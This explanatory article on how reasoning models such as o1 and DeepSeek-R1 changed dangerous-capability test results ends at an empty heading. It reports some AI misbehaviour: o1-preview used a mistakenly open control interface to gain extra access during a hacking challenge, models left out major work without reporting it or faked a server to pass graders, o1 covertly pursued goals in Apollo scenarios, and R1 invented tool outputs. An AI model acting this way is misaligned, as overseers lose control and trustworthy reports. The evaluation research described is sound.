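# How reasoning models changed dangerous capability findings from late 2024

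## What reasoning models are and how dangerous capabilities are tested

Large language models produce text one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from everything before it. Until late 2024 the leading ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were chat models, which started answering a question immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Other companies, including Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, released their own reasoning models within months.

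By late 2024, the larger developers were already testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers, or carry out long tasks without supervision. Reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4o on a number of these tests. It is harder to tell why, because developers rarely changed only the training method. A new model might also have a larger base model, better tools, or far more computing power for each answer.

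### Chat models and reasoning models

Chat models and reasoning models both begin with pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict huge amounts of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Further training turns it into a chat model, largely by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A chat model can reason in writing if a user asks it to go step by step, and this often helps. But models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less as their reasoning grew longer, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

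Reasoning training tackles that weakness with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems that a computer can easily mark, many of them in mathematics and programming, and each correct final answer strengthens the patterns of output that led to it. DeepSeek's published version does not reward the intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, described a model that had learned to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its own mistakes and drop an approach that was not working. The chain of reasoning matters because a model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each fragment of text it writes, so it can do far more if it writes several thousand words before answering than if it must answer at once. It can also use its earlier results, as a student does with scratch paper.

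There are two sources of performance gains, and they are easy to confuse. Reasoning training changes the model. Increasing test-time compute means using more computing when someone runs the same model, whether for longer thinking, more steps with tools, or more attempts at the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inference-time scaling" for letting a model use more computing on intermediate steps.

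OpenAI's results on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, show gains from both training and extra computation at answer time. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, but GPT-4o's only to 13%. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers from o1 and chose among them with a trained scoring function, the score was 93%. The 19-point rise from 74% to 93% came from using more computation on a model that had already finished its training. The 62-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 is harder to attribute because OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting, so the gap combines the effect of the training with the effect of the long chains of reasoning that the training made worthwhile.

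The gain also varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, o1's single-answer score in physics was 93%, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o. In biology it was 69%, compared with 62%. This is probably because long derivations help with physics problems, while many biology questions require knowing a particular fact, which more thinking can't supply. Results from mathematics may therefore not carry over to biological risk.

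The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* attributed recent advances primarily to reasoning training and extra computing at the time of use, rather than to larger models. That judgement covers AI in general, and much of the evidence for it comes from mathematics and software. A few months later, Bengio's team added that more computing in initial training was still improving models.

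### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Where they can, developers test a pre-mitigation version of the model, an internal version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. They also try different prompts, tools, settings and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, but they cannot be sure of bringing out all of it. In its o1 system card, a public account of how it tested the model, OpenAI (2024) described its results as a lower bound because longer runs, better prompts or different software around the model might bring out more.

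The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice quiz. A harmless question might ask which vitamin prevents scurvy and offer four answers. A computer can mark thousands of these in minutes, and experts can take the same quiz for comparison. OpenAI's harder versions cover tacit knowledge, which people learn by working in a laboratory and seldom publish. But the model only has to pick the right answer from a list, and guessing among four options earns about a quarter of the marks. If the testers elicited the model's abilities well, a low score is decent evidence that it lacks the knowledge, but a high score doesn't show whether that knowledge would help anyone in practice.

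In open-ended laboratory troubleshooting, the model has to find the mistake in a procedure and give the remedy without a list of answers to choose from. For example, a school class might try to extract DNA from strawberries and see no white strands because the instructions called for warm alcohol instead of ice-cold. OpenAI built a test like this by rewriting 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set made by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question contains a common published protocol with a serious error added, along with a description of the result. OpenAI also had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the questions. This format is closer than multiple choice to the help a novice would need, but it tests only written answers, so a good score does not mean that a novice could carry out the corrected step by hand.

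In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. In a beginner's challenge, the solver might find the flag by decoding a sentence in which every letter has been shifted three places along the alphabet. Scoring is automatic and mostly unambiguous, and the challenges range from school to professional contest level. They measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a small system built to have one, whereas a real target may have no exploitable flaw and has defenders.

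Agentic tasks give the model a goal and a computer. A scaffold, the software around the model, passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results, for dozens of rounds if necessary. An everyday example would be finding the cheapest train to York next Friday and adding it to a calendar. Such tasks catch failures that a quiz misses, because a small early mistake can ruin a later step. They are also easy to score too low or too high. A poorly built scaffold can make a capable model fail. As an example of a score that was too high, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a run in which the model had to put a language model on a remote server and make it available to other programs. The model set up a web server of the right form with no language model behind it, and the automatic grader passed the attempt.

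Expert probing relies on judgement instead of a marking scheme. Specialists question the model at length and decide whether it gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere. They notice things that no question-writer thought of, including errors the model states confidently. But experts can disagree. When nine specialists in nuclear and radiological threats rated 42 conversations with o1, four conversations were initially rated High, and further reviewers lowered all four ratings. Experts also have to guess whether a novice would benefit, since they are not novices themselves.

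A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well they do. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly gave experts and novices either the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests. Because assignment is random, these trials give the best evidence that the model itself caused any difference. They are slow and expensive, and safety limits what researchers can ask people to do. OpenAI's participants answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so the trial did not test whether they could carry out those stages.

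Evaluators often report scores on CTF challenges and agentic tasks as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. A larger *k* can raise the score considerably. On OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, GPT-4o scored 63% at pass@1 and 95% at pass@100. Consensus@k is stricter because it grades only the most common of the *k* answers.

### Risk levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

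OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In the CBRN category, Medium roughly meant real help to experts, and High meant enough help for someone with basic training. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated High or lower. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative. It replaced this version in April 2025. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI's first under the new version, found that neither model reached High in any of the new version's three categories.

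Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September 2023, an AI Safety Level, or ASL, is primarily a set of safeguards, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. "An ASL-3 model" means a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous capability but do not yet add much to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 is for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to replicate on their own, and it requires stronger protection against both theft and misuse. A developer can therefore apply ASL-3 as a precaution, without having shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out the level of uplift that ASL-3 is meant to guard against, as its *System card* (2025) explains.

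### Where chat models stood in mid-2024

In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline Medium for persuasion. The persuasion rating alone made its overall rating Medium. o1 received the same overall rating, even though it was rated Medium for both persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

GPT-4o scored very low on the hacking and autonomy tests behind those Low ratings. With ten attempts at each of 172 CTF challenges, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials on autonomous replication tasks, it completed some steps but never a full task. These tasks cover what a model would need to do to copy itself elsewhere and acquire resources. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also tested a simple GPT-4o agent on 86 multi-step tasks.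 OpenAI reported that METR found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4.

In biology, by contrast, GPT-4o scored 69% on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, using the consensus of ten answers. OpenAI later reported in the o1 card that the median expert scored 57% on its test of this kind, and that every model in the comparison scored higher. So a chat model rated Low for biological threats was already ahead of the typical expert on one of the tests, a result that reflects the limits of multiple-choice tests more than GPT-4o's ability.

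Anthropic's best model of the period, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in June 2024 with an ASL-2 classification. On an internal test of agentic coding it solved 64% of problems, where its predecessor Claude 3 Opus had solved 38%. In Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* the company also reported gains in the risk areas, none of them past its thresholds of concern, and described them as consistent with incremental training and elicitation. Chat models, in other words, were still improving quickly by familiar means when the reasoning models arrived. The main releases after that were:

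- September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models
- December 2024: the full o1, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model
- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base model as V3
- February 2025: OpenAI's deep research, a reasoning model that searches the web; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or think first; and GPT-4.5, a larger chat model from OpenAI
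- April 2025: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini
- May 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4
- July 2025: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer

### Three meanings of "step change"

Calling these releases a step change in dangerous capability could mean three things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: a jump in the level of capability, a faster rate of improvement, or a new way to increase capability by using more computing power when the model runs.

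A jump in level means the new model scores far above the best earlier one on the same test. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same tools and number of attempts, and often they do not. On CTF challenges, OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts with up to 30 rounds of tool use each, and gave o1 twelve attempts with up to 60 rounds each. The extra attempts and rounds may explain some of the difference between their scores.

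Showing that improvement has sped up takes scores from a series of models. If scores rise five points a quarter, jump by twenty once and then return to five, capability has jumped but the rate of improvement has not lastingly changed. A lasting change from five points a quarter to ten is a faster rate, even if no single release stands out. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o cannot distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate. Two of Anthropic's chat models were 26 points apart on coding, so one large gap should not be taken as a new trend.

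Testing whether money can buy capability means comparing the same model on different budgets. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. If hacking or biology scores rise in the same way, a pre-release test on one budget will understate what a user with more money can later get from the same model. How far the programming result applies to other tasks depends on how easily someone can check an attempt. A contest server marks each submission automatically, and the flag in a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenge is either right or wrong, but a laboratory experiment can take weeks to fail and may not show which step went wrong.

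## OpenAI o1, the first reasoning model to be tested

OpenAI published dangerous capability results for o1 twice, in September 2024 for an early version called o1-preview and in December for the full model. Both times it compared the new model mainly with GPT-4o. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, also examined o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They compared it with GPT-4o, o1-preview, and both the original June 2024 and upgraded October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison with Claude matters because a reasoning model could beat GPT-4o without beating the best chat model available at the time.

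None of these testers had exactly the model that OpenAI released. OpenAI ran its dangerous capability tests on a near-final version, then improved how well o1 followed instructions and output formats. The base model had not changed, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the results in the system card were largely not from o1, and that the model tested often did worse than o1-preview. METR also had an earlier version, and the institutes' version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Such faults hardly matter in a quiz but can make a model fail a task that takes fifty tool calls, so o1's scores on agentic tasks are more likely to be too low than its quiz scores.

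### Written biology tests

In December OpenAI reported that o1 scored 59% and GPT-4o 41% on 350 multiple-choice virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The questions test whether a model can work out from text and images what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Each model's score was based on the most common of its 32 answers to each question. The gain of 18 points was larger than the seven points o1 had gained on GPQA's biology questions.

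Some other biology scores hardly changed. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 67% on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and o1-preview scored between 67% and 69%, depending on whether the model had refusal training. OpenAI called the two-point lead non-trivial, and in December it used the same word for o1's lead without giving a figure. On 33 questions about DNA cloning, a routine laboratory technique, GPT-4o scored 39% and o1-preview scored 36% to 39%. Each question is worth three points, so there is no sign of a gain.

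The format of a test could matter as much as the choice of model. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, GPT-4o scored 57%, the near-final o1-preview about 73% and the final o1-preview 81%. When OpenAI removed the answer options, the lead over GPT-4o shrank to 8 points for both o1-preview and o1, and every model scored below the median scientist's 42%. Part of the smaller lead comes from scoring, since OpenAI used the most common of 32 answers for the multiple-choice version and single answers for the open-ended one. But long reasoning probably also helps a model rule out wrong options, which it can do only on the multiple-choice version.

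US AISI found a similar effect with LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology research tasks. The institute rewrote five groups of 40 questions about DNA and protein sequences so that models had to supply the answer instead of choosing from a list. On four of the five groups, o1 and the other models generally did worse than on the multiple-choice versions. Some of the wrong answers were very close. For example, o1 gave a length of 380 when the correct answer was 379. The drop therefore partly reflects strict marking, and a person using the model might not care about an error of one.

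o1 did better on two other tests that offer no answer options. BioLP-Bench is a published test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported 36% for o1-preview and 33% to 34% for o1, which put them 13 to 16 points above GPT-4o and a little below the experts' average of 38%. OpenAI also wrote 50 open-ended questions from problems that working virologists and molecular biologists had met in their own careers. On these, all the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points. The gains on open-ended questions therefore ran from 8 points to about 16. That is a real improvement, though much smaller than the 62 points that separated o1 from GPT-4o in mathematics.

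Without tools, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five parts of LAB-Bench that US AISI used, all except the questions about tables in research papers. With access to the programming language Python and some standard biology software, o1 came close to the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The tools also helped the other models on these questions, so a model did not need reasoning training to benefit from them. The tools made little difference on the 33 cloning questions, but o1 matched the experts when US AISI took the most common of 20 answers instead of a single one. US AISI did not try this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

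### What experts made of o1's answers

Multiple-choice and short-answer tests leave out most of what a person would want from an adviser, so OpenAI also tested long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. It found that o1 and o1-preview did well on the four practical stages, often far outscoring GPT-4o, but that all the models did poorly on coming up with a plan. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview graded the answers. OpenAI checked the grades against a biosecurity expert's, but a model may still favour answers that resemble its own.

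Human judges reached a similar verdict. OpenAI showed biologists pairs of answers to the same question, one from a model and one from an expert who had used the internet, and asked which was better. The expert answers came from the three highest-scoring in the earlier GPT-4o trial. With 46 judges, the pre-mitigation o1 won 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding, and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure. In September, with 44 judges, OpenAI had reported 52%, 61% and 54% for GPT-4o on the same measures, and 72%, 70% and 74% for o1-preview. GPT-4o was therefore roughly level with the experts, and most of the improvement came with o1-preview.

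These results are among the most impressive in either card, but they are judges' opinions of text. Nobody carried out the procedures, so the 80% is a guess about ease. The judges may also have been too generous. External testers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some subjects because it gave more detail, which could lead people to trust it when it was wrong.

In another trial, six biologists had a week to answer the long questions with o1's help. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone and said it sped up their searches. Two said it helped significantly by giving them information they would not have found online. It also invented things and got details wrong. OpenAI had reported the same counts for o1-preview in September, when some of the experts preferred the internet for narrow questions. The trial is weak evidence about how much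 o1 would help anyone else, because it had no comparison group and only six participants, who were already specialists.

OpenAI also tested whether o1 could help design a new chemical or biological weapon, as opposed to reproducing a known one. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, worked through 34 scenarios with the pre-mitigation model. They rated 22 Medium and 12 Low, and none High or Critical. The model was good at pulling together published research, but the specialists did not find that it helped significantly more than existing resources with designs that were both new and workable. Overall, OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and rated it Medium in biology on that basis. Non-experts would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills.

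### Biology tasks on a computer

o1 was much less impressive when it had to do something. OpenAI gave several models three jobs that a laboratory assistant might do on a computer: using a program that predicts protein structures, looking up a genetic sequence in a public archive, and placing an order for DNA. With a simple scaffold, o1 succeeded at the archive lookup 83% of the time and never at the other two. With a scaffold built for web browsing, it managed the lookup 17% of the time and still failed the rest.

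GPT-4 Turbo, an older chat model, placed the DNA order every time with the browsing scaffold. So did o1-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, while o1 never succeeded and o1-preview succeeded 10% of the time. OpenAI judged GPT-4 Turbo the most capable model on these tasks and concluded that no model could yet automate them. The results are too erratic to rank the models confidently. For example, the released version of o1-preview always succeeded at the archive lookup, while the pre-mitigation version never did. OpenAI also described the scores as success rates over ten runs, but some scores are 17% or 83%, which ten runs cannot produce, so some runs are presumably missing.

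### Hacking

In the December tests, o1 solved 46% of high-school, 13% of college and 13% of professional capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, with twelve attempts at each. o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. This is plausible, because OpenAI improved o1's instruction-following before release, and the final model may have done better. OpenAI also reported that o1 often produced a good idea but carried it out badly, and sometimes stuck with a strategy that was not working.

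GPT-4o's scores are hard to compare with either model's because the test method changed. GPT-4o scored 19%, 0% and 1% in the August test, which allowed fewer attempts and fewer rounds of tool use. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 43%, 0% and 7% for the final o1-preview. In December, it reported 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview, calling the difference slight and attributing it to an updated method. At professional level, o1-preview gained about nine points between its two tests, more than the six points that had separated it from GPT-4o. Comparing o1's December scores with GPT-4o's from August would therefore badly exaggerate the effect of reasoning training.

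Even the September scores need careful interpretation. A near-final version of o1-preview had solved only 27% of the high-school challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones, so late changes to the model made a large difference. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were also shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. A shortcut can be useful to an attacker, but it can let a model pass a professional challenge without the advanced skill that the challenge was meant to test.

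One of o1-preview's shortcuts went well beyond the challenge. A fault in OpenAI's test system had stopped the target computer from starting. The model searched the network for it, found a control interface that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used this to start a new copy of the target that displayed the flag. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but noted that the model had gained extra access to reach its goal. AI systems had long been bad at changing plans after a failure when hacking. This run suggests an improvement that the low solve rates don't capture, although OpenAI did not see similar behaviour from o1 in December.

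The joint institute test gives a fairer comparison, because every model had the same tools and limits. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from professional-level contests, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 18 of the 40 at least once. o1-preview and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 14, the June version 13 and GPT-4o 11. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. One would expect long reasoning to help there, since breaking a cipher is largely mathematics. o1 also kept solving new challenges late in its attempts, after the other models had levelled off, so the 100-message limit may have held o1 back more than the others.

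UK AISI found no such lead. It used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which reduces the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. Experts had graded each challenge by the skill it required. At the level of a technical person with no security background, o1 solved 79% within ten attempts and the October Claude solved 90%. At the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the field, Claude solved 46%, while o1 solved 36% according to the detailed results and 46% according to the summary. UK AISI considered most of the differences to be within the margin of error. Only o1 failed to solve one challenge at the next level up, which Claude solved, and there was no vulnerability discovery or exploitation challenge that only o1 could solve.

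### Autonomy and software work

METR's tests show how much a scaffold can change a result. METR compares a model's average score on its multi-step tasks with that of people working under different time limits. On a basic scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by adding a choice among six options at each step. OpenAI reported that with this version, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people given two hours per attempt. Because this result is an average over all the tasks, it does not mean that o1 could do any job that takes a person two hours.

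The comparison with Claude was uneven because Claude ran on the basic scaffold, while o1's scaffold chose among six options at every step, which takes more computing. But Claude might not have gained much from o1's scaffold. When METR adapted a scaffold in a similar way for o1-preview in September, OpenAI reported smaller and mixed effects on other models. The adapted o1-preview only matched Claude, so o1 was probably an improvement on o1-preview, if METR's two adaptations were equally good.

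o1's true ability may have been higher still. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were likely to be spurious, for example because o1 used its tools incorrectly, and it did not treat its result as a good upper limit. It also saw o1 succeed at a task that had defeated every public model, in which the solver has to work out the hidden rules of an environment by experiment. METR had no information about the tool formats that o1 had learned in training. A developer with that information could presumably have removed some of the failures cheaply.

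OpenAI's own tests show a similar difference between answering questions and carrying out tasks. On multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, o1 scored 18 points above GPT-4o. On MLE-bench, which tests models on past machine learning competitions, the o1 models led GPT-4o by at least six points. With ten attempts, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions, and o1 did so in 24%. On the autonomous replication tasks, OpenAI found that o1 could do many of the individual steps but, like GPT-4o, could not complete any of the main tasks. The automatic grader again passed a few incomplete attempts, in which the model had left out major parts without reporting it or had used an easier component than the one in the instructions.

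The institutes again found that o1 performed about as well as the best chat model, this time on AI development. US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which a model must make a machine learning system more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting version, and 100% means matching the best human result. The table shows these scores beside those from Cybench, with each model tested under the same conditions.

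| Model | Cybench, one attempt | Cybench, ten attempts | MLAgentBench, average attempt | MLAgentBench, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | 28% | 24% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26% | 33% | 30% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 35% | 49% | 78% |
| o1 | 35% | 45% | 48% | 81% |

o1 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on an average MLAgentBench attempt, but so did the October Claude. o1 was ahead on the best of ten attempts, by eight points over Claude. With only nine tasks, a lead of that size could easily be chance.

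UK AISI reported a 50% success rate for o1 on software engineering tasks and 67% for the October version of Claude. Both succeeded on only 2% of machine learning tasks. On the hardest research questions that required web browsing, o1 succeeded 26% of the time and Claude 12%. But on a test of whether the model notices that its tools are faulty, o1 scored 24%, while o1-preview and Claude both scored above 70%. Such a large drop from o1-preview to o1 looks more like a problem with the version tested than a loss of ability.

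Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that o1 could scheme. In scenarios designed to bring this out, it sometimes covertly pursued a goal its developer or user did not share.

### Where o1 was a jump in level

The strongest evidence for a jump is in written biology, specifically troubleshooting and advice. Judges had found GPT-4o's answers about as accurate as an expert's, but they clearly preferred o1-preview's, and o1 later gained 18 points on virology. Even here, OpenAI compared o1 only with its own models. The tests did not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they can't show how far o1 was ahead of the best chat model. There was no comparable jump in tacit knowledge or in carrying out biology tasks on a computer.

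At hacking, o1 was moderately better than GPT-4o. It solved four more of the 40 challenges on the US test than the October Claude, but did not beat it on the British one. In autonomy and software work, o1 was well ahead of GPT-4o but clearly ahead of Claude only on METR's adapted scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself gained 19 points on an average MLAgentBench attempt between June and October, another sharp improvement in a chat model.

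Reasoning training may not explain all of the gains in biology either. OpenAI did not say in its system cards whether o1 had the same base model as GPT-4o, and it named scientific literature as a key part of o1's public training data. Some of the improvement could come from a base model with more knowledge of biology.

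## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: one base model before and after reasoning training

DeepSeek published far more about its models than OpenAI did about o1 and GPT-4o. It built the chat model V3 and the reasoning model R1 on the same base model, V3-Base, and anyone can download all three. V3 and R1 also differ in other parts of their training, but comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training than comparing most other pairs does.

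R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and short programming problems, but only slightly better at the longer tasks that METR uses to test for dangerous autonomy.

### How the training works

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method, and the journal Nature published a revised version of their paper in September 2025. The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation, and it repeats four steps:

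1. The model writes 16 separate answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first and a final answer at the end.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 or 0. In programming it runs the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to answers that mark clearly where the reasoning stops and the answer starts.
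3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the model makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers to 17 × 6: 102, 92, 112 and 108. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards the correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If all four answers use the required format, they all earn the same format reward, which cancels out when the program subtracts the mean.

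With three right answers and one wrong, each right answer instead gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the correctness score. The method therefore depends on questions the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out ability the model already has.

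Two more rules keep the updates stable. One limits how much an update can gain by changing an answer's probability. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. DeepSeek also avoided using another AI model to score answers to reasoning problems, because the model in training might have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

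### How R1-Zero improved, and what it cost

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. No rule rewarded long answers or self-checking, but the average answer grew steadily longer, until the model was writing hundreds or thousands of tokens (fragments of text) per problem. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

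Late in the training run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and scores and answer lengths both jumped when it did. So even in this unusually well-documented case, the effect of training is mixed up with the effect of using more compute per answer.

However, more computing does little without reasoning training. On competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 solved 62% using about 8,800 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 25% using about 700. GPT-4o has a different base model, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training. Guo and colleagues also tried taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers, which used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely helped. The 16 answers were independent, so none could correct an earlier one.

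DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 per hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, R1 for $82,000 and preparing training examples for $10,000. The total excludes the training of V3-Base, which DeepSeek had put at about $5.6 million in its V3 technical report, using the same rental price. The reasoning training therefore cost about a twentieth as much as training the base model.

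### Where R1 was better than V3

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and often ignored instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, roughly a quarter of which were unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table shows DeepSeek's own results for the three models.

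| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39% | 78% | 80% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36% | 50% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59% | 76% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 42% | 43% | 49% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 50% | 12% | 53% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86% | 47% | 83% |

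On the 2025 AIME, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 and R1 averaged 11.3. The exam took place after R1's release, so R1 was not just repeating answers from its training data. But R1 fixed only seven percentage points more of the software faults than V3, and R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, fixed about the same number as V3. Some of R1's small lead may come from the software examples that DeepSeek added later.

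V3 is also an imperfect baseline because its chat training had already raised its mathematics score a great deal. The base model's score was roughly the 15.6% that R1-Zero had at the start of its training, while V3 scored 39%. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, part of the chat training used reasoning examples written by an internal R1 model. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore probably understates what reasoning training adds to a base model, but it is still a good way to see what R1 added to a strong chat model.

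### Autonomy and AI research

METR tested both models as agents on tasks in hacking, AI research, software engineering and autonomous replication. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported a horizon of slightly over 30 minutes for V3 on 83 tasks. Three weeks later, *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported slightly over 35 minutes for R1 on 76 tasks, and slightly under 33 for V3.

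A gain of two or three minutes is very small compared with R1's gain in mathematics. METR allowed up to 8 million tokens per run for R1 and 2 million for V3, and it worked harder to elicit R1's abilities. Both differences should have helped R1.

V3 and R1 were just as close on AI research. METR tested them on six problems from RE-Bench, in which a model has to improve a machine learning system and can run experiments. R1 did slightly better than V3. Given 16 hours, each model did about as well as o1 in one hour. METR found it surprising that R1's chain of thought had not helped more, since the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview had been much larger.

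In June 2025 METR tested both models again, with eight attempts at each of 131 tasks. V3's horizon was 18 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 35, and R1's was 27 minutes, with a range of 14 to 51. The ranges overlap heavily, but a modest improvement is more likely than none, because both models attempted the same tasks and so share some of the uncertainty, and R1 scored higher both times. METR expected that a larger token budget would not have helped V3 much.

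On the same scale, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes and o1-preview had one of 22 minutes, about 2.4 times as long, while R1's horizon was about 1.5 times V3's. OpenAI may have trained o1-preview on a wider range of tasks or started from a better base model, and METR ran the two OpenAI models on different scaffolds. An updated V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025 reached 23 minutes, so updating the chat model alone closed about half of the original V3's gap to R1.

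DeepSeek's choice of training problems probably explains much of the poor carry-over. Nearly all were questions that a program could mark quickly. Guo and colleagues wrote that R1 had not improved much at software engineering because they had done little reinforcement learning on it, since each attempt takes so long to evaluate. They also listed tool use as a weakness. A model can become excellent at solving a problem in one long stretch of thought without learning to run a command, read the result and change its plan.

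Weak elicitation may also explain some of it. METR saw R1 call a tool and invent the result before the tool had run. R1 also sometimes issued several commands when METR had asked for one, and it recovered poorly from its mistakes. V3 had similar problems, such as repeating a failed action many times. METR noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks in less than a week and thought that basic agent training could improve the model significantly. METR had no help from DeepSeek and ran both models through outside hosting companies, so its results are better evidence of how the released models performed in an ordinary scaffold than of their full capabilities.

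### Hacking and biology

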